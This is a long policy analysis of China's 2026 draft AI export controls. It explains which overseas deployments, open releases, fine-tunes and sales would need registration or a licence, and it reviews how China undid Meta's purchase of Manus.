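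Communication scheduling determines when each message travels and by which route. In an ordinary cloud data centre, thousands of customers send unrelated messages, so the load tends to even out. During training, many cards send large amounts of data at the same moment and can block one link while other links stand idle. In *Towards Network Infrastructure Research for the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhai, Cao and colleagues identify load balancing as one of the main challenges of such networks. Good scheduling also sends one batch of results while the cards are still calculating the next.

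The fourth technology lets different kinds of chip work on the same model. If half the cards in a cluster are twice as fast as the rest and every card gets the same amount of work, the fast ones are idle half the time and the cluster loses a third of its possible output. The software has to divide the work so that all the cards finish at the same time, and allow for differences in memory and programming tools. This matters a great deal in China, where companies may own Nvidia chips from before the American controls as well as chips from several Chinese makers.

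Clusters of 10,000 cards are no longer exceptional in China. The country has 52 computing sites of at least that size, and the company Sugon has built a cluster of 100,000 cards, according to 中财网's *BIS新规封堵云端算力 国产算力链加速替代* (2026). But the threshold is high enough to exclude most computing centres built for a single company or university. It is also roughly the size needed for the largest models. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Purple Mountain Laboratories, 2025), a white paper on linking data centres, says the industry generally expects models with 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters to need 10,000 to 100,000 cards.

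Counting cards is a crude measure because it treats slow and fast cards alike. The November American rule instead limits the total processing performance that overseas data centres may supply to Chinese companies without a licence. 财新网's *美国限制GPU出口东南亚和巴西 中企海外租用算力之路阻断* (2026) puts that limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H200 chips, so a cluster of 10,000 H200s would be about 13 times the limit. As cards become faster, the Chinese threshold will allow more powerful clusters unless the ministries change it.

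A seller could also divide a large order to stay under the limit. Twenty-six CloudMatrix systems have 9,984 processors, just under the limit if each processor counts as one card. Or a buyer could order three centres of 4,000 cards each and connect them later, since the white paper is about how to train one model across several centres. The American rule counts associated data centres together, and the final Chinese text could do the same.

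### Selling a complete data centre

Suppose a Chinese company agrees to supply both finished equipment and know-how for a data centre with 12,000 cards that it will build for a customer in the Gulf. 荣 says that the company would need a licence to export the complete hardware and software plan for such a centre, or to transfer the source code or copyright of the system that manages it. The other rows in the table follow from the general rules on technology exports.

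| Part of the sale | Likely position if the ministries adopt the draft |
|---|---|
| Servers, cards, switches and cables | No licence under the catalogue |
| Complete plan for building and connecting the cluster | Licence needed |
| Source code or copyright of the management system | Licence needed |
| Management software that the buyer can run but not read | Unclear |
| Training for the buyer's engineers in restricted methods | Licence probably needed, because technical services can be exports |

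Many sales could depend on how the ministries classify the management software in the fourth row. A customer needs this software to run the centre but can use it without learning how it works. If the ministries treat an installed copy as a product, the company could keep the source code in China and sell almost everything else freely. If they treat it as technology, any working centre above the threshold would need a licence.

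The company could sell the equipment alone, but the customer would need someone else to make 12,000 cards work together. Only the solar controls in MOFCOM's announcement cover equipment, so Chinese makers of cards and switches have more freedom than makers of advanced solar equipment. A Chinese company that builds and runs its own data centre abroad could use automatic licensing.

### Cyber tools

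The draft's information-processing group contains two entries on cyber security. One would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code (AFP, *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports*, 2026), and the other would restrict exports of technology that uses AI to search for software flaws. Voiceprint recognition, which identifies people by their voices, is also restricted.

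MOFCOM's spokesperson gave safety as the reason for the controls on malicious code. Such technology could help someone attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems, or get past a country's security defences. The spokesperson said that if non-state groups or other malicious actors obtained it, they could endanger national security and the common security of humanity. The stated aims are to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

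These reasons support a prohibition more than a licence, because a licensing officer cannot control what a buyer does with such a tool or who copies it. But defenders also need to search for flaws, since they must find a weakness before they can repair it. Licensing the tools for that search lets officials approve a sale to a software maker that wants to check its own products and refuse one to a buyer they distrust.

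The ministries restricted both subjects in a more general form in 2020. The draft would treat malicious code more severely when AI generates it, but keep the search for flaws in the restricted class. China's 2021 rules on software flaws forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. The new entry would instead control the method of finding flaws.

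The threshold for these entries is less clear, because the spokesperson described both technologies by what they do and gave no figure. Many general-purpose models can write code and check it for errors, so a very broad reading would restrict most of the capable models that Chinese companies make, and might prohibit some. That would conflict with the spokesperson's assurance that the great majority of AI technologies will remain free to export, so the entries probably apply to specialised tools and methods. The ministries could make this clear by using the test they propose for sensitive agents, which is whether a company built the technology specially or mainly for the listed use.

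## Which kinds of overseas business count as exporting a model

A Chinese company can earn money abroad from a restricted model without exporting it. MOFCOM's spokesperson said that the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Foreigners can therefore use a model freely as long as it stays in China. Some exports qualify for automatic licensing, a simplified process that the spokesperson said grants licences almost on filing.

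Until the ministries adopt the draft, a company only has to register such transfers.

### Five questions for an exporter

MOFCOM explained its position mainly through examples. Together with the announcement, they suggest five questions that a company can ask in order:

1. Does the technology meet the control points of a proposed entry? If not, it is outside the new rules.
2. Is this exact technology already public, for example through an open release or an academic paper? If so, it is outside the rules.
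3. Does the technology move from China to a place abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control? If neither happens, the business is outside the rules. Lightweight deployment on a user's own device is also outside them.
4. Is the technology in the prohibited part of the list? If so, the company may not export it.
5. Is the transfer one of the cases that the ministry has chosen for simpler treatment? If so, the company can apply for an automatic licence. If not, it needs an ordinary licence.

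A company that stops at the first question may still have to register its contract, as it would for any freely exportable technology. The second question comes before the fourth because the announcement's exclusion for public technology covers all 23 AI technologies, including the prohibited ones. A published method of generating malicious code is therefore outside the new entries.

| Business | Outcome if the ministries adopt the draft |
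|---|---|
| Serving foreign users of a restricted model from machines in China | Outside the rules |
| Selling phones with a lightweight model inside | Outside the rules |
| Installing an already published model for a foreign customer | Outside the rules |
| Publishing the weights of a new restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Copying an unpublished restricted model to the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
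| Installing an unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary licence |
| Selling a foreign company the unpublished training code of a restricted model | Ordinary licence |
| Giving a foreign company an unpublished model trained on core data | Prohibited |

### Services that leave the model in China

The spokesperson said that providing access to a large model through an API, an app, a website or hosted software does not count as exporting it. Hosted software, or software as a service, runs on the provider's machines, and the customer uses it in a browser. If those machines are in China, the model's weights stay there.

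The developer also keeps control of the model and can refuse a customer, limit the number of requests or shut the service down. It can't do any of this once a customer has the weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the distinction could let developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving the government more oversight of sensitive transfers.

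A foreign competitor could still copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which means collecting many of the model's answers and training another model to imitate them. It could do this through an ordinary API account, and the export rules would not stop it. But the copy is usually weaker than the original, and the competitor doesn't get the Chinese developer's training methods.

The location of the machines matters more than the type of service. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou serves customers in Indonesia from Hangzhou, then copies the weights to a data centre in Jakarta so that answers arrive faster. The customers use the same API, but the weights have left China. The spokesperson listed services without mentioning where the servers are. Under the ministry's test, copying the weights to Jakarta is an export, although answering customers from Jakarta is not. The developer would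 probably need a licence for each new version it copied.

The spokesperson also mentioned only restricted models when giving the assurance about services. If a model trained on core data stays in China, foreigners could apparently use it through an API under the ministry's test. But the prohibition is probably meant to keep the data in the country, and the model's answers could reveal some of it. A developer should ask MOFCOM before offering such a service.

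### Installing a model abroad

Overseas local deployment means installing a model on a foreign customer's own machines. A bank in Dubai, for example, might ask a Chinese developer for this to avoid sending its clients' records to China. The spokesperson said such deployment falls within the controls if the technology is restricted. The developer can install a published model without a licence, but needs an ordinary licence for an unpublished restricted one.

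The spokesperson said that the milder treatment of automatic licensing may apply when the developer installs the model on its own cloud abroad, because the risk is relatively controllable. The weights are outside China, but no foreign company has them, and the developer can delete them. The Hangzhou developer could therefore probably get an automatic licence for Jakarta if it owned the cloud there.

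Many developers do not have their own cloud. Alibaba and Tencent run data centres in several countries, but a start-up would usually have to rent machines, perhaps from an American cloud company or from Alibaba's overseas business. It is unclear whether officials would accept either arrangement. They could, because the spokesperson gave a company's own cloud as only one example of controllable risk. If they don't, the largest companies will have an easier route abroad than their smaller competitors.

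A developer could make a similar argument for a sealed system, in which it delivers the encrypted model to the Dubai bank on hardware that runs it but prevents the bank's staff from copying the weights. The transfer would still be an export, because the weights would be in Dubai. But the risk might be no greater than on a rented cloud, so the developer could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

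### How light is "lightweight"?

The ministry makes an exception to its test for lightweight deployment on a user's own device, even though the weights leave China inside each phone, laptop or car. The spokesperson did not explain why, but it is probably because small models have limited ability and licensing every device that contains one would be impractical.

Most models that run on a phone are too small for the size-based restriction to cover them. The exception matters more for a model restricted for another reason, such as an assisted-driving model that a carmaker trained on important data. The exception would apparently let the carmaker sell cars abroad with the model inside, even if it needed a licence to give the model to a foreign partner.

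MOFCOM has not defined "lightweight". One way to make a lighter model is to train a small model to imitate a large one, which usually costs a good deal of ability. Another is to store each weight less precisely, using 4 bits, for example, instead of 16. This reduces the memory needed to a quarter and often has only a small effect on the answers. The memory for the weights alone is:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

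| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 100 billion | 200 GB | 50 GB |
| 2 trillion | 4,000 GB | 1,000 GB |

A good phone can run the smallest of these models at 4 bits, and a powerful desktop computer can run the middle one. The largest needs a server or several linked computers even after compression. If "lightweight" only means compressed, a company could install a 2-trillion-parameter model on a foreign customer's server and claim the exception. That would defeat the control on local deployment, so the ministry presumably means much smaller models. A limit on parameters or memory would make clear which models qualify.

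### Research, standards and other cases for automatic licensing

The spokesperson listed five kinds of AI export that qualify for automatic licensing or similar measures:

- open release of AI technology
- computing centres that Chinese companies build and run for themselves abroad
- the manufacture of chips abroad
- joint research that uses foreign resources
- participation in international standards.

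The last four all give a Chinese company something it may be unable to get at home. For example, a chip designer may need a foreign factory, and a laboratory may need a foreign partner's equipment. Ordinary licensing could slow work that benefits China's own industry.

An overseas computing centre counts only if the Chinese company both builds and runs it. A centre owned jointly with a local partner is harder to classify, especially if the partner's engineers help to run it.

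Joint research is the easiest case to abuse. A laboratory in Shanghai might send an unreleased model to a university in Singapore, which provides computing power and researchers to improve it. The ministry seems to have this kind of project in mind. But when the project ends, the university would still have the weights unless the contract required it to delete them. A company could also present an ordinary sale as joint research by having the buyer contribute a few engineers. Officials would need to know what each side contributes and who keeps the results.

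Standards work involves smaller transfers. A company that wants its method of communication between agents to become an international standard has to explain the method to foreign competitors in detail. Under ordinary licensing, it would need preliminary approval before substantive negotiations, and its competitors might agree on a different method while it waited.

The spokesperson also promised more help with exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. The promise covers technology that members need to build capacity, share technology and make rules together. The spokesperson did not say whether help means automatic licensing, a faster review or something else. The promise also does not clearly cover an ordinary commercial sale to a company in a member country, so the seller should expect to need the usual licence.

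This preference complicates the claim that China treats all countries alike. In *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, describes the Chinese standards as non-discriminatory and based on technical measures, in contrast to American rules that sort countries by sensitivity or alliance. The thresholds are the same for every destination, but the destination still matters if exports to members of an organisation get easier treatment. Unlike the American approach, China's offers members an advantage and does not name countries to exclude.

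### How the draft treats open releases

The draft treats an open release more leniently than a private transfer to one customer, even though people in almost any country can download an open model. According to Caixin, models that are already open are outside the controls, and future open releases can get automatic licences.

Both parts can apply to the same model at different times. Suppose a developer finishes training a model with 3 trillion parameters:

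1. While the weights are private, the developer needs an ordinary licence to install the model for a foreign customer.
2. To publish the weights, the developer needs an automatic licence.
3. After publication, the weights are public, so the developer or anyone else can install them abroad without a licence.

A developer that expected a slow review of its contract with the Dubai bank could therefore publish the model and install the public version instead. It could no longer charge the bank for exclusive access, but it could still charge for installation and support. In this respect, the draft makes publishing a model more attractive.

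The leniency makes more sense as industrial policy than as security policy, since a malicious user can download a published model as easily as a bank can. A private transfer may strengthen one foreign competitor, while an open release also gives the model to Chinese companies and encourages developers abroad to build on Chinese technology. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* reports that developers around the world have been turning to Chinese models because they are cheaper than American ones. A strict licence for open releases would put that adoption at risk.

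MOFCOM's announcement excludes technology that has "entered the public domain" through open source, academic papers or similar means. The phrase must mean that the public can get the technology, not that nobody owns it, because developers normally keep the copyright in an open model and publish it under a licence. A model that anyone can download clearly qualifies for the exclusion. It is less clear whether a model qualifies if the developer must approve each user or allows only research use.

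The announcement also doesn't say whether the publication has to be lawful. If an employee leaked a restricted model, its weights would be as available as those of any open model. A company could even publish a model without a licence and then claim it was public. MOFCOM could prevent this by limiting the exclusion to technology that its owner published lawfully.

Publishing a model's weights on a Chinese website probably does not avoid the need for a licence. A developer could argue that foreigners who download the weights from a server in Shanghai, not the company, take them out of the country. But the spokesperson listed open release itself as a kind of technology export, without limiting this to foreign websites.

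### What a filing before release changes

Before 16 October 2026, a developer could publish a model as soon as it was ready, and officials might learn of the release when everyone else did. An automatic licence would require the developer to file before release, so officials would know which model was coming and have a chance to object.

The timing matters more for an open release than for other exports. If officials discover a problem with a private sale, they can stop further deliveries and press the seller to recover the technology. Nobody can undo an open release, so objecting is effective only before publication.

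The ministry's spokesperson said that the exclusion and automatic licensing would help build an open-source ecosystem and international exchange. The early evidence is consistent with this. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. Because registration is not a licence, this doesn't show how quickly officials would handle licences.

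Yuyuan Tantian also gives a safety argument for openness. Testing a leading model for risks costs far less than training it, and when the weights are public, more researchers can examine the model, reproduce problems and build safety tools. This is a good reason to allow most releases. The low cost of testing also makes it more practical for officials to have a model checked before release.

The worry is that developers would come to need permission to release their model weights openly. In July 2026, three months before the draft, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed stricter measures with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. These would restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Trivium China Podcast then discussed how export controls could change the release of Chinese weights. Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of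 technology policy research, said on the podcast that the government was trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risks, among other priorities.

The October draft is milder than those talks suggested, since it does not restrict services and gives open releases an easy approval process. But that process would make it easy to tighten controls later. Once every developer of a restricted model has to file before release, officials can delay a particular model without writing a new rule. They may not have to refuse a licence, as the sale of TikTok showed. A developer that expects questions may postpone a release or keep its best model private.

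How serious this is depends on whether officials must grant an automatic licence. The Foreign Trade Law has long provided for automatic licences for some freely traded goods. The authorities use them to monitor trade and must grant them on application. If the same applies to open releases, the filing mainly gives officials information. If officials can refuse or ask for more time, the automatic licence is a faster version of the ordinary one. The spokesperson said that exports can "basically" go ahead on filing, which leaves room for exceptions.

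Most open releases will probably continue, as the ministry says, because China benefits from them and the first two companies had little trouble. But the critics are right that a developer of a restricted model would no longer be legally free to publish it without asking. Treating the licence as granted after a fixed deadline would remove much of the worry.

### Fine-tuned versions of public models

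Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task or customer. Suppose a company in Shanghai takes a model with public weights and more than 2 trillion parameters and fine-tunes it on a Saudi oil company's records. The new weights are not public, so if the Shanghai company sends the complete new model to Saudi Arabia, it exports an unpublished model above the parameter limit.

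On a strict reading, the draft would require an ordinary licence for this, even if the fine-tuning changed very little. It would not require one if the Saudi company downloaded the public model and did the fine-tuning itself, because nothing unpublished would leave China.

The format of the changes may also matter. Many developers fine-tune a model by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. An adapter for a model with 2 trillion parameters might have only a few billion. The Shanghai company could send just the adapter, which would be far below the parameter limit, and the customer could combine it with the public model to get the same fine-tuned model.

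It makes little sense for the licence to depend on whether the company combines the two files before or after sending them abroad. A better test would be whether the unpublished changes are significant in themselves, for example because they raise a model into the global top ten or contain important data. Until MOFCOM explains its approach, a company that sends a complete fine-tuned model abroad has good reason to treat it as new technology.

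### Staff, subsidiaries and buyers abroad

Large developers often have engineers in several countries who share a codebase. If an engineer in Singapore opens restricted training code stored in Beijing, the technology has physically moved abroad, but it is less clear that the company has exported it. The Regulations define an export as trade, investment or cooperation, and an employee reading the employer's own code does not fit neatly into any of these.

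The case is stronger if the engineer works for a subsidiary. A Singapore subsidiary is a separate company, so letting it use the parent's code could count as licensing the code for use abroad. Regular access might then count as a series of exports. A single approval for a whole project would be more workable than one for every update, but the ministry hasn't offered this. Companies could reduce the problem by keeping the most sensitive code and weights on machines that only staff in China can access.

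Nationality does not matter under the ministry's test, though it can under the dual-use regime. A Chinese engineer who takes a copy of restricted code to Singapore moves it out of China, but a foreign engineer who reads it in Beijing does not.

The announcement requires registration when the owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign party, even if no files move. For example, an American company that bought a Beijing developer would gain control of its models without moving its servers. According to 荣, the transactions that the new rules actually restrict include such changes of control, transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and overseas deployment of unpublished models.

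A company might try to avoid this by moving abroad before a sale, as Manus did. 荣 reports that a research institute at Fudan University criticised Manus for doing so. Under the draft, such a move could itself be an export if the company transferred restricted technology from its Chinese business to its overseas one. Technology staff developed from scratch after the move would be outside the ministry's test, but new code usually builds on old code. The State Council's rules on overseas investment, in force since 1 July 2026, also govern such moves. 荣 describes them as controlling what companies do with their people and shares, while the catalogue identifies the technology that China wants to protect.

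## What an exporter must file

A company must currently register with MOFCOM before exporting a technology on the draft list. If the ministries adopt the draft, the company will instead need a licence for most of these technologies, which takes longer to get and which officials can refuse. Two other sets of rules, on foreign investment in China and on Chinese investment abroad, can also stop a transfer. China used the rules on foreign investment to undo Meta's purchase of Manus.

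### Interim registration

In Announcement No. 48, MOFCOM lists four situations that an exporter has to register.

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Transfer of ownership to someone abroad | A developer sells its agent software, with all rights, to a Japanese company |
| Licence to use technology from China abroad | A developer lets a bank in Dubai install an unpublished model |
| A foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China | An American company buys a Beijing developer |
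| Any other case that MOFCOM specifies | MOFCOM sends a company a notice about a planned joint project |

The last category lets MOFCOM extend the duty without issuing a new announcement. MOFCOM's spokesperson added that exporters of the listed solar equipment must also register, even though they sell machines.

Registration applies to all 40 technologies, including the 14 that the ministries propose to prohibit. A company may still export one of those 14 after registering, unless another law forbids it. If the prohibition took effect during a contract, the company would have to stop the remaining deliveries.

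The duty also applies to exports that a company had begun but not finished by 16 October, a point stressed by Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, whose views China Money Network (2026) summarised. For example, a developer that signed a contract in August, delivered a model in September and owes the customer an improved version in December has to register before the December delivery. It is less clear when an export under a long licence counts as finished. If the customer received every file in September but may use them for five years, the export may have ended in September or may continue for the full five years.

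The exporter registers online and has to state:

- who the exporter and the recipient are
- the destination country or region
- the technology and what the recipient will use it for
- the expected value of the export.

One form can cover several technologies that go to the same recipient at the same time, such as three models licensed to one bank in a single deal. Otherwise each export generally needs its own form, so a developer that licenses one model to three banks files three forms.

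The form suits a sale better than an open release. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the recipient is anyone who downloads them, the destination is the whole world and the expected value may be zero. MOFCOM's announcement doesn't list open release among the four situations, but the second probably covers it, because an open-source licence gives people abroad permission to use the model.

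Interim registration may also apply to some deals that the final rules would not cover. For example, Chinese drug companies often license their discoveries to foreign companies. The spokesperson said that the new controls would exclude such licensing for certain cell and gene therapy platforms, but the announcement requires registration of licences for use abroad in general. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at the firm BZW, told the press that the registration requirement could affect investments, intellectual property deals and company sales, particularly in biopharmaceuticals.

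The exporter decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, and can consult either ministry if it is unsure. Registering in doubtful cases takes little effort, but it gives officials the customer's name and the price. It may also weaken the company's position later, because a developer that registered an agent in 2026 would find it awkward to claim in 2027 that the same agent was below the thresholds and needed no licence.

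### Whether officials can refuse or delay a registration

Announcement No. 48 gives officials no power to refuse a registration and sets no waiting period. As worded, it allows a company to export as soon as it has registered. MOFCOM has not specified whether a company counts as registered when it submits the form or only when an official accepts it. If acceptance is required, slow handling would delay the export.

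The spokesperson said registration is meant to show how much demand there is to export these technologies, to help manage them better and to guard against potential risks. The last purpose makes sense only if officials can act on what they read. MOFCOM can temporarily restrict a technology, or the two ministries can adopt the relevant entry early. An official can also ask the company to wait, and many companies would.

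The announcement sets no penalty for failing to register. The penalties for unlicensed exports probably apply, because the spokesperson cited Article 18 of the Foreign Trade Law. If officials instead treated the duty like ordinary contract registration, a company would risk only a warning and a small fine.

Interim registration doesn't appear to replace contract registration. Most technologies on the draft list are still freely exportable, so their exporters will probably have to file both.

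| | Contract registration | Interim registration | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Freely exportable | On the draft list | Restricted under the catalogue in force |
| When to file | After the contract takes effect | Before the export | Before substantive negotiations, and again after signing |
| Can officials refuse? | Not if the papers are in order | No power to refuse in the announcement | Yes |
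| Is the contract valid without it? | Yes | Probably | No |

### How to get an ordinary licence

The State Council's Regulations set out the licensing procedure. MOFCOM and MOST added detail in 2009 in their Measures on prohibited and restricted technology exports. A company that wants to export a restricted technology goes through six steps:

1. It applies to the commerce department of its province or, in a city such as Beijing, to the municipal one.
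2. The commerce department and its science counterpart review the application within 30 working days.
3. If they approve, the exporter receives a letter of intent, which is the preliminary approval. It is valid for three years.
4. The exporter negotiates with the foreign side and signs a contract.
5. The exporter submits the contract, the letter of intent, a list of the technical materials it will hand over and proof of the parties' legal status. Officials check that the contract is genuine and decide within 15 working days.
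6. The exporter receives the licence, and the contract takes effect on that day.

The review in step 2 has two parts. In the trade review, the commerce department considers whether the export fits China's trade and industrial policy and its international commitments. In the technical review, the science department considers national security, science policy and whether the export would help Chinese industry, for instance by bringing orders for equipment. Some technologies also need a secrecy review under separate rules.

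The two official stages can take 45 working days, or nine weeks if there are no public holidays. Negotiation between them may take months. The main decision comes in the first stage, before the parties have settled the price or final terms, and the second stage is mostly a document check.

If the parties change the main terms of a licensed contract, the exporter has to apply again. This rule is easier to follow for a factory process, which may stay the same for years, than for an AI model. A three-year contract with a new version every quarter has 12 deliveries. If each one needed the full procedure, official reviews could take up to 540 working days in total, or more than two years. The parties could try to avoid this by describing future versions in the original contract, but officials might be reluctant to approve a model that doesn't exist yet.

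### What a company may not do before the letter of intent

A company may not hold substantive negotiations over a restricted technology, or make any legally binding commitment to export it, until it has the letter of intent. The Measures don't define "substantive". A company can probably describe its product, demonstrate it and ask whether a buyer is interested, but it probably can't discuss the price, the delivery dates or which source code the buyer will get. A non-binding outline of terms is harder to judge, because it commits nobody but usually results from real bargaining.

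This order conflicts with usual practice in international deals, where the parties sign a contract and make completion conditional on official approvals. Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots jurisdiction in the Meta Manus transaction*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, recommends such conditions for cross-border deals in general. For restricted technology, a condition in the contract isn't enough, because the parties have already negotiated by the time they sign it.

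The buyer of a whole company will want to examine its source code before naming a price, but if the buyer's engineers abroad read restricted code, the seller may already have exported it. To avoid this, an independent expert in China could inspect the code and report only on its quality. The seller could also apply for the letter of intent before the buyer sees anything confidential, but it would then have to tell officials about a sale that may never happen.

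### Penalties under the licensing rules

The Regulations set different penalties for different breaches. The table gives those for conduct that is not a crime.

| Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Exporting a prohibited technology, or a restricted one without a licence | Warning, confiscation of the proceeds and a fine of one to five times their amount |
| Going beyond what the licence allows | Warning, confiscation of the proceeds and a fine of one to three times their amount |
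| Getting a licence by deception | Loss of the licence |

A company that earned 10 million yuan by exporting a restricted model without a licence would lose that money and also pay a fine of 10 to 50 million yuan. The formula works badly when the exporter earns nothing. A developer that published restricted weights without a licence might earn nothing from them, so the threat of prosecution or a ban from the trade would matter more than the fine.

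Model weights don't pass through a customs post, so officials are more likely to notice the payment than the transfer. The spokesperson said that exporters of solar technology must show their licence when they complete foreign exchange, banking, tax and customs procedures. A software exporter needs a licence or a registration certificate for the same procedures. A company that exported without the required document could therefore have trouble bringing the payment into China.

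### How Meta bought Manus and China undid the sale

Manus is the best-known recent case of a foreign company gaining control of Chinese AI technology. It predates the 2026 draft but involved most of the events an exporter now has to consider. The dates up to April 2026 come mainly from the Chambers analysis.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology starts up, and its engineers later develop the early version of Manus |
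| About 2023 | The group sets up a company in Singapore |
| March 2025 | Manus opens to invited users |
| April–May 2025 | The company raises $75 million, led by the American investor Benchmark |
| Mid-2025 | The headquarters and core team move to Singapore |
| 29 December 2025 | Manus announces that it is joining Meta |
| 8 January 2026 | MOFCOM says it will assess the deal |
| 27 April 2026 | China prohibits the acquisition and orders the parties to undo it |
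| 11 August 2026 | Manus tells users that it is separating from Meta |

By December 2025 Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million. Formally, Meta, an American company, was buying a Singaporean one. The deal closed that month, and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations by the time of the Chinese decision, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a note from the American law firm O'Melveny.

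On 8 January MOFCOM said it would work with other departments to check the deal against the rules on export control, technology trade, investment abroad, data transfers and cross-border mergers. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for now. MOFCOM said in April that it was not aware of this.

The decision of 27 April came from the foreign investment security review office of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) described the decision as a one-line statement. The office gave no reasons, and the law allows no appeal.

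The parties then had to separate two companies that had worked together for months. Manus warned that some users might lose data they had created with its agent, as *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reported. By September Manus was operating independently under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). A seller can return money and shares, but this doesn't undo what Meta's engineers learned from the code. Requiring a licence before the transfer is meant to prevent this problem.

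### Which law China used

China used the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021, to unwind the Meta-Manus deal. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. The Measures apply to direct and indirect foreign investment in China, and require a filing before a foreign investor takes control of a company in an important field, including key technologies and internet services. The three stages of the review take 15, 30 and 60 working days, and the last can be longer in special circumstances (Zhou, *The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026).

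The office never explained how a sale between an American and a Singaporean company counts as investment in China. It referred to the acquisition of the "Manus project", not of shares in a particular company. The Chambers analysis plausibly suggests that officials treated the Chinese research, the team and the later Singapore business as one continuous project, which Meta was buying indirectly.

Nobody has shown that Manus broke the rules on technology exports. MOFCOM listed those rules only as something to assess and published no finding. Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, thinks the deal raised serious concerns under the rules because Manus had developed its technology largely in China. That may well explain the officials' concern, but the catalogue then in force had no entry for agents and gave officials little to rely on. The security review didn't require a catalogue entry or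 a threshold, since officials only had to find a risk to national security.

State media presented the decision as narrow. In April, Yuyuan Tantian argued in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* that China was not prohibiting AI companies from going abroad. Zhou concludes more broadly that moving to Singapore will not protect a sale if the technology, people and data remain closely connected to China.

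### Whether the 2026 draft would have caught Manus

Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, so the proposed tests for large models would probably not have applied to it. Zhou attributes Manus's value to its algorithms, system architecture and the way it coordinated several models. These fit the proposed entry on agents.

Manus never published results on that entry's benchmarks, but other figures give some indirect evidence of whether it meets them. At its launch in March 2025, it reported solving 57.7 per cent of the hardest tasks in GAIA, a public test for AI assistants. If one failed step ruins a task, this result requires about 97 per cent success on each step for 20-step tasks, or about 95 per cent for 10-step tasks. Both are above the planning benchmark's 90 per cent, although GAIA doesn't measure how accurately an agent divides up a task. In July 2025, Manus also introduced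 a feature that ran more than 100 agents at once, above the draft's minimum of 60.

Manus's technology would therefore probably have been restricted by the end of 2025, and perhaps as early as that spring. It would not have been prohibited, because Manus made a general assistant, not a tool for defence or government.

The licence would have been needed earlier than most accounts of the case suggest. If the Beijing company sold or licensed its code to the Singapore company, that transfer was the export, and it happened by mid-2025. When Meta bought the Singapore company in December, control changed only over technology still in China. If none was left there, officials would have had nothing to license under the catalogue at that point.

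Officials would then have had to judge a transfer within one group of companies, months before Meta's purchase, and might well have approved it. The catalogue would have covered the technology without necessarily stopping the sale. The security review, however, came when officials knew who the buyer was.

A missing licence could still have caused trouble for Meta, because the Singapore company might not have legally owned the technology it was selling. A careful buyer of a company that has moved out of China would now ask to see the licence for the move as well as the approvals for the purchase.

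Interim registration alone would have required Manus only to tell MOFCOM about the transfer to Singapore before going ahead. MOFCOM would still have known about the transfer in advance, instead of beginning its assessment after Meta had closed the deal.

### Technology inside an investment abroad

A company can also send technology abroad as part of an investment. For example, a developer might give its model to a new subsidiary in Singapore in return for shares instead of selling it. The State Council's rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, directly address such transfers.

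Article 13 forbids investors to export or use technology, goods, services or data whose export the state prohibits, according to CTILS's *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime*, a review of legal changes in the summer of 2026. Zhong Lun reads the article as extending the technology export rules to transfers within an investment, such as licences, technical services and technology contributed in return for shares. A developer that gives restricted technology to its subsidiary therefore can't avoid the licence requirement by calling the transfer an investment.

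The technologies on the draft list are not yet prohibited or restricted, so Article 13 doesn't stop an investor from sending them abroad, though the investor still has to register the transfer. Article 15 may matter more in the meantime, because it provides for a national security review of outbound investments that involve sensitive industries, technologies or data. Officials could consider an advanced agent sensitive before the catalogue lists it.

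The outbound rules also add penalties better suited to investments. The fine under the technology Regulations depends on the proceeds, which are hard to calculate when a company receives shares in its own subsidiary. If an investor breaches the security review, Article 28 lets officials order it to stop, dispose of its shares or assets by a deadline and pay a fine. CTILS also mentions bans on further investment. These penalties apply in addition to those under other laws.

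A company that did today what Manus did in 2025 could face three procedures: registration or a licence for the technology, a review of the investment abroad, and a review of the foreign purchase. Approval in one does not guarantee approval in the others. The outbound rules can apply when the company moves, whereas the foreign investment review did not apply to Manus at that point.

Article 22 also requires an investor to comply with Chinese rules on state secrets, data and export control before giving evidence to a foreign court or investigator. A Chinese developer whose subsidiary is sued in California might therefore need to check the catalogue before handing over its training code.

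### Companies' experience since 16 October 2026

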